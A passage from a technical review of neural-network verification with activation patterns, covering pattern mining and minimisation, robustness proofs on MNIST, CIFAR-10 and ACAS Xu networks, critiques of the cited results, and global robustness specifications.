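| Red | 7 | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| Red | 2 | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| Red | 1 | on | on | off | off | on | on |

At δ = 1, a neuron belongs to the pattern only if it has the same state for all ten points of the class. For the green class, this leaves out neuron 2, so the pattern is A = {1, 4, 6} and D = {3, 5}. For the red class, it leaves out neurons 1 and 6, so the pattern is A = {2, 5} and D = {3, 4}.

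The paper prints a different red pattern, with neuron 4 on and neuron 5 off. This must be a misprint, because none of the red points follow it and two of the green points do.

No input can follow both patterns derived here, because neuron 4 must be on for green and off for red. Neuron 3 is off for all 20 training points, so it does not help separate the classes, but the algorithm still includes it in both patterns. Both patterns therefore exclude any input that switches neuron 3 on.

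The same counts show what happens at lower values of δ.

| δ | Green pattern | Green points that follow it | Red pattern | Red points that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1, 4, 6 on; 3, 5 off | 10 | 2, 5 on; 3, 4 off | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1, 4, 6 on; 3, 5 off | 10 | 2, 5 on; 3, 4, 6 off | 9 |
| 0.8 | 1, 4, 6 on; 2, 3, 5 off | 8 | 1, 2, 5 on; 3, 4, 6 off | 7 |

At δ = 0.8, seven of the ten red points follow the red pattern. Neuron 1 excludes two of the other three, and neuron 6 excludes one.

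Some parts of the plane belong to neither region, and the patterns don't specify an output there. Geng, Le and colleagues draw a green point close to the edge of the green region. Even a small norm ball around this point reaches the unspecified area, where the network may output "red", so a verifier can prove only a small ball. The green region, unlike the ball, can extend much further in other directions.

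### Slanted and dented regions

Researchers were using neuron states to describe groups of inputs before 2022. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, looked for sets of on and off neurons that guarantee a particular output. Their example network is small enough to show what shapes such regions can have. It has two inputs and four neurons:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

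c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b),  d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b).

The pattern in which a is on and b is off requires x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Each condition describes one side of a slanted line, and together they form a wedge that starts at the origin and widens downwards without end. Inside the wedge b is 0, so c is half of x₁ − x₂, which is positive, and d is 0. The score for class 1 is c − d and the score for class 2 is d − c, so class 1 has the higher score at every point in the wedge.

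The point (0, −1) lies in the wedge. A ball of radius 0.5 around it has a corner at (−0.5, −0.5), where both scores are 0 and class 1 no longer has the higher score. A verifier can therefore certify only balls around this point with a radius below 0.5, while the wedge contains points as far away as (30, −40).

Neurons in later layers can produce non-convex regions. Neuron c is off at (−1, −1) and (7, 3) but on at their midpoint, (3, 1), because a = 2 and b = 4 there, which gives 0.5a − 0.2b = 0.2. The region where c is off therefore contains both points but not their midpoint, which is impossible for a ball, a box or an ellipsoid.

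Gopinath and colleagues prove that a pattern's region is convex with flat sides if the pattern fixes every earlier neuron that feeds into the neurons it contains. Those earlier neurons are then either zero or linear in the input, so each later neuron adds one linear condition. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) also proves that regions are convex when the pattern fixes every neuron. If some earlier neurons are free, the region is a union of convex, flat-sided pieces, with at most one for each combination of the free neurons' states.

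Each piece tends to contain very few real inputs. Gopinath and colleagues found a pattern in the fifth layer of an ACAS Xu network that fits about 109,000 of their 384,221 recorded inputs, all with the advice "clear of conflict". When they also fixed the earlier neurons for some of these inputs, they got 3,600 pieces. They could prove all of these, but together the pieces contained only 5,532 inputs, about 1.5 each. A useful pattern therefore has to leave many neurons free, so that its region combines many pieces.

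The two papers also search for patterns differently. Gopinath and colleagues train a decision tree on the neuron states of one layer, which usually gives many patterns for each class. The fifth layer of the ACAS Xu network yielded 834 for "clear of conflict" alone. Geng, Le and colleagues look for a single pattern per class that can include neurons from every layer.

### Three properties to prove

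A mined pattern only summarizes the training data, so a verifier still has to show that the network behaves as intended on every other input that follows the pattern. Here R_i is the region of the pattern for class i, and f_i(x) is the network's score for that class. Geng, Le and colleagues check three properties.

| Property | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Non-ambiguity | R_i ∩ R_j is empty for all i ≠ j | no input follows the patterns of two classes |
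| NAP robustness | f_i(x) > f_k(x) for all x in R_i and all k ≠ i | every input that follows the pattern gets its label |
| NAP-augmented robustness | the same, for all x′ in R_i with max_i \|x′_i − x_i\| ≤ ε | the same, but only inside a norm ball around x |

If NAP robustness holds for every class, non-ambiguity follows, because an input in two regions would have to get two labels. Non-ambiguity does not imply robustness, since a network that labels every input "3" could still have ten patterns that never overlap.

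Non-ambiguity is often easy to check. If one pattern requires a neuron to be on and another requires it to be off, as with neuron 4 above, no input can follow both. (The paper states that the property fails in this case, but its reasoning shows that the property holds.) If the patterns do not conflict directly, a verifier has to search for an input that follows both.

In another of their examples, with two non-negative inputs, one pattern requires 0.1x₀ − 0.6x₁ > 0 and the other requires 4.2x₀ − 4.2x₁ ≤ 0. To satisfy both, the first input would have to be more than six times the second and also no larger than it, which is impossible. Their printed query uses ≥ instead of >, which admits the single point (0, 0), where both sums are zero.

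NAP-augmented robustness is weaker than ordinary local robustness at the same radius. It covers only the points in the ball that follow the pattern, so an adversarial example that departs from the pattern at even one neuron does not violate it. The definition also doesn't require the reference input at the centre of the ball to follow the pattern. If that input doesn't, the verified region excludes it and may even be empty, in which case the property holds trivially.

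### Fewer cases for the verifier

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) writes a ReLU as an either/or condition: either s ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or s ≥ 0 and the output is s. A pattern fixes which case holds for every neuron it contains. For a neuron that must be on, Geng, Le and colleagues replace the either/or condition they give the verifier Marabou with two linear ones, that the output equals s and that s ≥ 0.

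They then add the opposite of what they want to prove as another condition, such as that some other label scores higher. If no input satisfies all the conditions, the property holds. This requires little or no change to the verifier. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) lists activation patterns among the tool's applications.

The MNIST network in the main experiment has four layers of 256 neurons. Geng, Wang and colleagues report that the pattern for digit 1 at δ = 0.99 contains 745 neurons, which leaves 279 of the 1,024 undecided. This reduces the number of combinations of states from 2^1024 to at most 2^279. That is still far too many to check one at a time, but the fixed neurons also narrow the possible values of the others, which can determine the states of many of those too.

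Gopinath and colleagues split the proof of an ACAS Xu property in two. They first proved that every input in the required range follows a certain fifth-layer activation pattern, and then that the pattern guarantees the right advice. The two proofs took seven minutes in total, compared with about 31 minutes for a direct proof. For the second proof to succeed, the pattern had to specify the states of 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.

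### Digit 1 over the whole input space

Geng, Le and colleagues took the training image of a 1 from their opening example and used Marabou to try to rule out each of the nine other labels in four regions, with a ten-minute limit.

| Region | Labels ruled out | Labels with a counterexample | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Ball of radius 0.2, pattern at δ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
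| Ball of radius 0.2, pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Every possible image, pattern at δ = 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The published table gives the last region as a ball of radius 1, which contains every image with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The network therefore classifies every possible image that follows the pattern as "1". This region is much larger than the plain ball, on which the verifier mostly timed out.

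The second row includes a counterexample for the label 9, for which the search of the plain ball timed out. Every point in the smaller region is also in the plain ball, so this is a counterexample for the ball too. Fixing neurons can evidently speed up the search for counterexamples as well as proofs.

The verified pattern fits 959 of the 1,135 test images of the digit 1, or 84%, whereas plain balls of radius 0.2 cover no test images. It fits none of the 8,865 test images of other digits, so with 95% confidence it fits fewer than about 0.034% of images of other digits from the same source.

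The proof does not show how close each of the 959 images is to the edge of the region. An attacker might be able to push one of them out of the region with a small change and get a different answer.

The abstract gives the result as "84% of the data on MNIST", but the figure is for this one digit. Geng, Wang and colleagues later used the same method and kind of network, also at δ = 0.99, and reported that the pattern for digit 1 covers 70.11% of the test images. The reason for the difference is unclear. Both figures are far above zero, but they differ too much for 84% to count as a precise estimate.

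### Coverage for the other digits

Geng, Le and colleagues counted how many test images follow each digit's pattern. "Own" means images of that digit, and "other" means images with a different label.

| Digit | Test images | δ = 1: own | δ = 1: other | δ = 0.99: own | δ = 0.99: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 980 | 967 | 20 | 775 (79%) | 1 |
| 1 | 1,135 | 1,124 | 8 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 2 | 1,032 | 997 | 22 | 792 (77%) | 4 |
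| 3 | 1,010 | 980 | 13 | 787 (78%) | 2 |
| 4 | 982 | 959 | 25 | 766 (78%) | 3 |
| 5 | 892 | 874 | 32 | 677 (76%) | 1 |
| 6 | 958 | 937 | 26 | 726 (76%) | 4 |
| 7 | 1,028 | 1,003 | 28 | 809 (79%) | 2 |
| 8 | 974 | 941 | 22 | 696 (71%) | 3 |
| 9 | 1,009 | 967 | 12 | 828 (82%) | 4 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,749 | 208 | 7,815 (78%) | 24 |

At δ = 0.95, only 2,924 test images follow their own digit's pattern, and one follows another digit's. At δ = 0.90, the counts are 778 and zero. Lowering δ removes nearly all the images that follow another digit's pattern, but also most of those that follow their own.

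Digit 1 has the highest coverage at δ = 0.99 and is the only digit for which the paper reports a proof over the whole input space. The 78% for all digits is the share of images that follow a mined pattern, whether or not a verifier has proved anything about that pattern.

Non-ambiguity also depends on δ. Geng, Le and colleagues could construct an input that follows both patterns for any pair of digits at δ = 1, but they proved that no such input exists for any pair at δ = 0.99. Some of these proofs needed Marabou, so the two patterns in those pairs had no neuron in opposite states, even though each pattern contained hundreds of neurons.

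If a verified pattern includes an image of another digit, the proof guarantees that the network will misclassify that image. Geng, Le and colleagues argue that many of the images in the "other" columns are mislabeled in the dataset. One is a test image labeled 7 that looks like a 1. They say it follows their verified pattern for digit 1, but their count at δ = 0.99 includes no such image. It probably follows the pattern at δ = 1, for which the verifier found counterexamples.

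### Patterns inside a norm ball

The remaining experiments test NAP-augmented robustness. Geng, Le and colleagues collected seven MNIST images from the 2021 verification contest, each with a known adversarial example in its plain ball. Six are for the four-layer network and one is for a six-layer network. The table shows how many of the nine other labels Marabou ruled out for each image.

| Image | ε = 0.05, δ = 1 | ε = 0.3, δ = 0.99 |
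|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 (1 counterexample) | 9 |
| 0 | 2 (1 counterexample, 6 timeouts) | 9 |
| 7 | 3 (2 counterexamples, 4 timeouts) | 9 |
| 9 | 6 (2 counterexamples, 1 timeout) | 3 (1 counterexample, 5 timeouts) |
| 1 | 5 (4 counterexamples) | 9 |
| 9 (six-layer network) | 0 (9 timeouts) | 9 |

With δ = 0.99, Marabou verified all seven images at ε = 0.05 and six of the seven at ε = 0.3. The balls still contain the known adversarial examples, but the proofs succeed because those examples do not follow the patterns. The results for the two 1s already follow from the proof over the whole input space.

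On the four-layer network, Marabou found an image that follows the pattern for digit 9 but the network does not classify as a 9, because the label 4 scores at least as high. NAP robustness is therefore false for this pattern, even though 82% of the test images of 9 follow it. High coverage and few wrong images in the test set do not guarantee that a proof will succeed.

Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. The network was a small convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs, and the seven images again had known adversarial examples. No pattern exists at δ = 1, presumably because no neuron has the same state for every training image of a class. As in the contest, Geng, Le and colleagues tested each image against only one other label, the next in the list of classes, with a limit of 30 minutes.

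| ε | Proved at δ = 0.99 | Proved at δ = 0.95 | Proved at δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 0.024 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 0.12 | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 |

The paper's claim to have made the verifiable bound on CIFAR-10 ten times larger is based on the three proofs at ε = 0.12 and δ = 0.90. Marabou found counterexamples for the other four images. Each proof rules out one wrong label and leaves the other eight untested.

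Geng, Le and colleagues point out that a ball of this size contains both good and garbage images. A counterexample that is a recognisable picture exposes a real mistake by the network, while a garbage one is a reason to refine the pattern. They do not report how many CIFAR-10 test images fit the patterns. On MNIST, the patterns at δ = 0.90 fit fewer than 8% of the test images, so the three CIFAR-10 proofs may cover very few photographs.

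## How far can activation patterns be enlarged, and do they still specify correct behaviour?

The mined pattern for the digit 0 has 751 requirements, each fixing the state of one neuron. Some may be unnecessary for the proof that every image in the region gets the label 0, and removing them would make the region include more real images. Geng, Wang and colleagues therefore pose the minimal-pattern problem, which is to find a pattern that a verifier can prove, but for which the proof would fail if any requirement were removed.

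A larger region is an improvement only if the verified label is also correct for the added inputs, which the proof does not establish.

### Removing one requirement at a time

Adding requirements to a pattern never enlarges its region, so it can remove counterexamples but cannot add any. This property is called monotonicity.

The simplest of the three algorithms that Geng, Wang and colleagues propose, Coarsen, works as follows:

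1. Verify the full mined pattern. If the proof fails, stop, because no smaller set of its requirements can succeed.
2. Remove one requirement and run the verifier again.
3. If the proof succeeds, leave the requirement out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Continue until every requirement has had one trial.

The four-neuron network from the previous section shows how this works. Its neurons are

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

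c = ReLU(0.5a − 0.2b),  d = ReLU(−0.5a + 0.1b),

and it answers "class 1" when c is greater than d. The point (0, −1) is in class 1 and has the pattern a on, b off, c on, d off.

| Requirement removed | Requirements left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a on | b off, c on, d off | proof succeeds |
| b off | c on, d off | proof succeeds |
| c on | d off | fails at (−1, −1), where c and d are both 0, so "c on" goes back |
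| d off | c on | proof succeeds |

The final pattern requires only that c is on. This is enough because c is on only where a is greater than 0.4b, and d is always off there.

The result depends on the order in which Coarsen tries the requirements. In reverse order, it removes the ones on d and c first and ends with "a on, b off", which is the wedge described earlier. Both results are minimal, since neither pattern can lose another requirement. But the pattern from the original order has half as many requirements, and its region contains the whole wedge. So a minimal pattern may not be the shortest or have the largest region. Geng, Wang and colleagues accept any minimal pattern.

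One pass is enough because of monotonicity. When Coarsen puts a requirement back, the proof fails without it even with all the other requirements still in the pattern at that point, so the proof also fails without it at the end, when fewer remain. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove the same result for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce the behaviour of the whole. They also show how one pass can fall short without monotonicity. In one example, removing any one of three components breaks the circuit, but removing a certain two together does not.

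Their method for finding the smallest circuit would also work for patterns. It finds groups of requirements that make the proof fail when removed together. Every valid pattern must keep at least one member of each group. In the four-neuron example, the smallest such groups are {a, c} and {b, c}, and the shortest pattern with a member of both is c alone. This search is slow for a long pattern, since testing every pair of 751 requirements would take 281,625 verifier calls.

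### Using fewer verifier calls

Coarsen makes about one verifier call per requirement. Geng, Wang and colleagues allow five minutes per call, so 751 calls could take up to 63 hours.

The second algorithm, StochCoarsen, removes requirements in random groups. In each round, it keeps each remaining requirement with probability θ and removes the others. If the proof succeeds, the algorithm continues from the smaller pattern; otherwise it tries another random selection.

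Suppose some valid pattern has s requirements. All of them survive a round with probability θ^s. A high θ makes success likely but removes few requirements, while a low θ removes many but usually breaks the proof. The best compromise is θ = e^(−1/s), which gives a success probability of 1/e, or about 37%. If the mined pattern has n requirements, the expected number of calls is then at most about

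e·s·ln n + s + 1.

With s = 10 and n = 10,000, the limit is about 260 calls, compared with 10,000 for Coarsen. But with s = 480 and n = 751, as for the digit 0 below, the limit is over 9,000 calls, 12 times as many as Coarsen needs. The guarantee is useful only when a very short pattern is enough. Nobody knows s in advance, so the program adjusts θ as it runs to keep the success rate near 37%.

The third algorithm, OptAdvPrune, uses adversarial examples to choose the requirements. It attacks the training inputs and records which neurons are on for each adversarial example. It then keeps every requirement that at least one of these examples violates and removes the rest. Suppose a valid pattern requires neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off and neuron 4 on, and an adversarial example violates only the requirement on neuron 4. That requirement must stay, because no other requirement excludes the example.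 If an example violates two requirements, either might be enough to exclude it, but the algorithm keeps both. It runs the verifier only at the end, and if the proof fails, it can look for more adversarial examples and try again.

For the four-neuron network with the single adversarial example (5.5, 4.5), OptAdvPrune keeps the requirements on b, c and d. The network puts this example in class 2, with b and d on and c off. The resulting pattern is valid, but two of its three requirements are unnecessary.

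Geng, Wang and colleagues call a neuron "essential" if it appears in any minimal pattern. The name is misleading because a, b and c are all essential by this definition in the four-neuron network, yet the proof still works if any one of them is dropped. OptAdvPrune's result can also miss some essential neurons, although they describe it as an upper bound on them. In one experiment, it selected 61 neurons, which included only 25 of the 31 that Coarsen had kept. If the verifier proves the 61-neuron pattern, this shows only that the shortest valid pattern has at most 61 requirements.

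### Results on tumours and digits

The first experiment uses a network with four layers of 32 neurons, trained on the Wisconsin Breast Cancer dataset. The second uses the same type of MNIST network as the 2022 study, also with δ = 0.99. Each cell below gives the number of requirements, then the share of that class's test inputs that follow the pattern.

| Class | Mined pattern | Coarsen | StochCoarsen | OptAdvPrune |
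|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, label 0 | 102; 81.40% | 31; 95.35% | 42; 92.34% | 61; 89.37% |
| Breast cancer, label 1 | 93; 80.28% | 32; 94.37% | 45; 91.52% | 54; 87.28% |
| MNIST, digit 0 | 751; 71.51% | 480; 98.78% | 532; 93.01% | 618; 81.32% |
| MNIST, digit 1 | 745; 70.11% | 491; 98.59% | 559; 93.68% | 630; 85.51% |
| MNIST, digit 4 | 712; 75.24% | 506; 97.45% | 562; 93.64% | 699; 84.12% |

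Coarsen needed 93 to 751 verifier calls, while StochCoarsen needed 25 to 47 and OptAdvPrune 1 to 21. On MNIST, StochCoarsen's coverage is about 4 to 6 percentage points lower than Coarsen's, but it uses more than 95% fewer calls.

The gain on MNIST is large. In the 2022 study, the pattern for the digit 1 at δ = 1 covered 1,124 of the digit's 1,135 test images but had counterexamples. Coarsen's pattern covers about 1,119 and is still proved correct. Testing each requirement with the verifier evidently works better than choosing requirements only by how often each neuron is on.

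The size of the gain is uncertain because the two studies report different starting coverage for the digit 0, as they do for the digit 1. Coarsen's gain is 20 percentage points instead of 27 if measured from the 79% that Geng, Le and colleagues found.

The breast-cancer gain involves few cases. The percentages for the mined and Coarsen patterns are consistent with test groups of 43 and 71 cases. If those were the group sizes, coverage for label 0 rose from 35 cases to 41.

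Coarsen's patterns may also not be minimal, because the algorithm puts a requirement back whenever the verifier times out. Some of the 480 requirements for the digit 0 may be unnecessary, and removing them could raise coverage further. Geng, Wang and colleagues do not say how often the verifier timed out.

Their results for most of the other digits are unusable. The Coarsen figures for 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 exactly repeat those for 0, 1 and 4, even though the digits have different numbers of test images. The entry for 9 also conflicts with the 2022 study. In that study, Marabou found a counterexample to the digit's mined pattern, so Coarsen should have stopped at its first step.

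Geng, Wang and colleagues also estimate that Coarsen made the regions about 10^5 times larger in volume for breast cancer and 10^6 to 10^9 times larger for the digits. These are rough estimates. The program starts from one training input in the region, changes one feature at a time until the input leaves the region, and multiplies the resulting widths as if the region were a box. The estimate can depend heavily on the starting point. For example, if both inputs of the four-neuron network run from −2 to 2, the wedge has an area of 4. The program gets 4 if it starts from (0, −1), but 0.8 if it starts from (0, −0.2). Even if the volume for the digits did grow by a factor of 10^8, the range of each of the 784 pixels would have grown by only about 2.4% on average.

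### One aircraft advisory

Geng, Wang and colleagues also tried patterns on the two-dimensional "weak left" region of ACAS Xu. According to the published paper, coarsening the pattern raises the verified share of the area from 21.37% to 54.43%.

An earlier version of the paper gives different figures:

| Source of the verified region | Share of the "weak left" region covered |
|---|---|
| Balls around three reference points | 4.23% |
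| Patterns learned from those points and their surroundings | 7.64% |
| One pattern shared by the three points | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern after coarsening | 32.43% |

Coarsening increases coverage in both versions, by a factor of 2.5 in one but only 1.2 in the other, and neither version explains the difference. The last two rows do not measure coverage of unseen inputs, because the pattern comes from the same region it is meant to cover.

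### A network too large to verify

Geng, Wang and colleagues could not verify any pattern for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in its fully connected layers alone. They ran OptAdvPrune without the final proof on five ImageNet classes, with about 1,000 training images and 350 test images per class.

The mined patterns covered 29% to 40% of the test images of their classes. After OptAdvPrune, the reported coverage falls for two of the five classes, in one case from 33.84% to 23.07%. Removing requirements from a pattern can only raise its coverage, so at least some of these figures must be wrong.

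The researchers also found indirect evidence that the patterns are meaningful. They made heat maps of the parts of each photograph that matter most to the network's answer, and the maps barely changed when they ignored the fully connected neurons outside the pattern. This suggests that the remaining neurons carry much of the information behind the answer, but an input could still follow the pattern and get another label.

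Experiments by Hadad and colleagues show that checks on samples can mislead. They looked for circuits that matched the full network on sampled inputs, then tested whether the match held throughout a small region around those inputs. It held for only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset. Circuits chosen with a verifier all passed and were only slightly larger.

### A region that always passes

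For any network and any class, the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class passes the robustness check without a verifier, however inaccurate the network is, because every input in the set gets the label the specification requires by definition. The set also contains the region of every verified pattern for that class, so no verified pattern can have higher coverage.

Coarsen moves patterns towards this trivial region. It reached it in the four-neuron example, where the network answers "class 1" exactly when c is on, so the final pattern is simply the set of inputs that the network puts in class 1. The breast-cancer patterns come close. The network's reported accuracy of 95.61% matches 109 correct answers on 114 test cases, and the two Coarsen patterns together cover 108 cases.

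A useless network can therefore get perfect scores. If a classifier answers "1" for every image, Coarsen can remove every requirement from the pattern for 1. The empty pattern covers all the test images of 1s, and its region contains every possible image. The only sign of a problem is that the other nine digits have no valid pattern.

The mined pattern has some connection to the right answers because it comes from training images that people labelled. It can also fail, as the pattern for 9 did, and such a failure is informative. Coarsen weakens this test because it keeps whatever passes, like the programs that enlarge a box and stop just before the network's answer changes. The labels also show only that the region contains many images of the right digit, not that it excludes other digits.

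In the 2022 counts, one test image of another digit follows the mined pattern for 0, and three follow the pattern for 4. If the later proofs concern the same patterns, the network's answer differs from the dataset's label on all four images. These images must also follow the enlarged patterns, since removing requirements never excludes an image. Geng, Wang and colleagues do not report how many more images of other digits follow the enlarged patterns.

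Their defence is that nobody can write down a definition of a handwritten 0, so a program has to learn the specification. They describe the norm ball as a learned specification too, but an extremely overfitted one, because it consists of one example and its immediate surroundings. Geng, Le and colleagues had even called their verified pattern for 1 a candidate "machine-checkable definition" of the digit. This criticism of norm balls is sound, but a definition of a digit has to make it possible to show that the network is wrong, and a region made only of inputs that the network already labels "1" can't do that.

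### Where the right answers could come from

The most direct remedy is to measure precision, the share of held-out inputs following a pattern that belong to its class. We can calculate this for the mined patterns from the 2022 counts. At δ = 1, 97.9% of matches between a test image and a digit's pattern were for the right digit, rising to 99.7% at δ = 0.99 and 99.97% at δ = 0.95. Shorter patterns covered more images but were less precise. If Coarsen reached the trivial region, following the pattern would provide no information beyond the network's answer. The original longer pattern could be more useful than the minimal one for deciding which answers to trust.

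*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that learns rules about neuron activity from inputs the network classifies correctly, then tests those rules on held-out data. In one MNIST example, a rule for the digit 2 fixes the states of 15 neurons. Its precision was 100% on the training data but 94.66% on held-out images, and it covered 18.44% of the relevant cases. A rule for the digit 5 had 100% precision and 78.18% coverage on held-out images, but it sets limits on the network's ten final outputs, so it is close to reading off the network's prediction.

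Prophecy can also try to prove a rule with Marabou. If the proof fails for the whole region, the tool narrows it, first to the neuron values of one example and then to that example alone. This guarantees that a proof eventually succeeds, but it may cover only one known input.

*AutoSpec* (Mao and Yan, 2024) scores generated specifications by accuracy and coverage, and gives a statistical guarantee of each specification's accuracy. Like ordinary test results, such guarantees depend on the data, so they provide little assurance about inputs that an attacker designs to follow the pattern.

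People could also inspect the region, as Geng, Le and colleagues did for test images that matched another digit's pattern, but nobody can view a 784-dimensional region as a whole or make sense of a list of 480 neuron states. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) instead lets experts write specifications in terms of concepts they can name. It uses CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, to interpret these concepts for the network under test. An expert can judge whether such a specification makes sense, but the analysis depends on CLIP representing the concepts in much the same way as the network does.

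A third option is to take the specification from something other than the network under test. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* presents SpecTRA, which collects observations of the conventional algorithm that a network is meant to replace and groups similar ones into specifications. The paper applies it to video streaming and internet traffic control, where the specifications exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities in the networks. A region made only of a network's own answers could not have exposed them. However, the method needs a trusted algorithm, and none exists for recognising handwriting.

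A specification could instead require a second network, B, to classify an input as 0 whenever that input follows the verified pattern for 0 in network A. A verifier could check this by joining the two networks at their inputs, much as Hadad and colleagues join a network to one of its circuits. Network B could fail this test, so passing would be informative. But if both networks learned the same mistake from the same data, the proof would not reveal it.

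*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) derives the right answers from a model of the physical world. Its example network estimates a camera's position and viewing angle from an image. The specification defines the possible positions and angles and describes how each combination produces an image, so the right answer for every such image is known. The method divides the possible positions and angles into small cells and compares the true values in each cell with the range of the network's outputs. This gives an upper bound on the network's error, which no activation pattern can provide. The method works only for tasks where the process that produces the inputs can be modelled.

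### Certificates and attack detection

Geng, Le and colleagues propose using verified patterns as certificates for individual predictions. Running the network on a new input already computes the neuron states, so checking whether the input follows a pattern takes almost no time, unlike verifying a norm ball around it.

But the run that shows which pattern an input follows also produces its label. Once the network has answered "1", a proof that inputs following this pattern get the answer "1" adds no information about that input. It doesn't show that the answer is right, or that it would stay the same after a small change. Evidence that the answer is right has to come from the pattern's precision on held-out data, which one can measure without a proof.

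Geng, Wang and colleagues also suggest that patterns can detect attacks. They took images that VGG-19 classified correctly and that followed their class's pattern, then used two standard attacks to make 100 adversarial examples from each image. Both the mined and the shortened patterns rejected every adversarial example.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't yet test a detector. The experiment appears to check whether each altered image still follows the pattern of its original class. A detector in use would see only the altered image and the network's new answer, so it would have to check the pattern for the new class. The researchers had patterns for only five of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The false alarm rate would also be high, because 60% to 71% of unaltered test images in these classes do not follow the pattern mined for their class.

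The attacks tried only to change the network's answer. An attacker who knew about the detector could also try to make the altered image follow the new class's pattern. For small networks, a verifier could search for such an attack. It would take a correctly classified 7, with a radius small enough that every image in the ball still looks like a 7, and check whether any of those images follows the pattern for another digit. A proof that none does would show that no attack within the radius can make the network classify this 7 as another digit and also get past the detector. In this specification, the right answer comes from the label of the image at the centre, and the network can fail to meet it.

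### Beyond small ReLU networks

Neurons in many modern transformer language models do not switch cleanly between on and off. Geng, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that two states may be too coarse even for ReLU networks, because a neuron that is barely on counts the same as one that is strongly on. Prophecy already allows thresholds on neuron values.

*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) extends thresholds to transformers. For each class, it looks for neurons whose values are usually above some threshold for inputs of that class and below it for other inputs, and combines the best ones into rules. It then masks words in the input to test which ones move a neuron's value across the threshold, so that people can read the rules in terms of words. The main demonstration is on a six-layer transformer that classifies tweets by emotion.

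These rules are easier to inspect than hundreds of neuron states, but they come without proofs. On four small benchmarks, they agreed with the network on 90% to 93% of inputs. Rules with that error rate are useful as explanations, but a verifier would reject them as specifications.

No other group appears to have repeated the minimal-pattern experiments. Replicating them on MNIST with StochCoarsen would take little computing time, since its 33 calls for the digit 0 could take at most 2 hours and 45 minutes. Researchers could also count the test images of other digits that fall within the enlarged patterns.

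## Can a specification do without a reference input?

A specification based on an activation pattern requires no reference input, but the pattern comes from the network under test, so it is a weak test of that network. A specification can instead cover the whole input domain, or a set of situations that an engineer describes without looking at the network or any labelled example.

### Global robustness for numerical outputs

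Many networks output a number, such as a steering angle. The usual requirement for them is that similar inputs produce similar outputs everywhere. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it over a box Ω that contains every allowed input:

For all x and x′ in Ω with max_i |x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε:  |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ.

This is the limit on score changes that Casadio and colleagues call standard robustness, except that it must hold for balls centred on every input. Bollig's small network, which computes the larger of two numbers, satisfies it with δ = ε over the whole plane, because the larger number changes by at most ε when each number changes by at most ε. This single property covers infinitely many balls, but like the local version, it doesn't establish accuracy.

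### Why labels cannot be stable everywhere

The obvious specification without a reference input requires a classifier to give the same label to any two inputs within ε of each other. If the input domain is a box, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can satisfy it. Suppose two inputs have different labels. The straight line between them stays inside the box and can be divided into steps no longer than ε. The label must differ between the two ends of at least one step, which violates the requirement. This happens however small ε is and however accurate the classifier is.

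The argument applies only to a domain without gaps. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier methods that divide the inputs by categorical features and compare only inputs in the same category. Dividing them this way fails when continuous measurements alone can change the right answer. Yang and colleagues' distances suggest that the set of real photographs does have gaps between classes, but a verifier would need a formula for that set to use those gaps.

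### Exempting uncertain answers

The usual repair is to allow the label to change where the network is unsure. A classifier's scores can be converted into probabilities with the softmax function, and the highest probability is the network's confidence:

conf(x) = e^(highest score) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels).

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) require every input within ε of x to get the same label as x if conf(x) is above a threshold τ. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, propose a weaker version that applies only when both inputs have confidence above τ. In their example, the network calls a picture a dog with 95% confidence and, after a small change, a cat with 60%. With τ = 80%, the 2024 version forbids this, while the 2026 version allows it, assuming the system will reject any answer with less than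 80% confidence.

Another of their examples has a single input x, a score of x for one label and a score of 0 for the other. Confidence reaches 75% when x is ln 3 (about 1.1) away from zero. With τ = 75%, the 2024 version holds for ε up to 1.1 and the 2026 version for ε up to 2.2. At ε = 1.5, the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 violate the 2024 version because the network is just over 75% confident at 1.1 and gives the other label at −0.4.

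With such a proof, a system can run the network once on each arriving input and read off the confidence, instead of calling a verifier to check a ball around that input. Suppose an attacker changes x to z, and the network's confidence in z is above τ. Under the 2024 version, the network must have given x the same label, because the property also applies to the ball around z, which contains x. Under the 2026 version, x either had the same label or had a confidence of τ or less.

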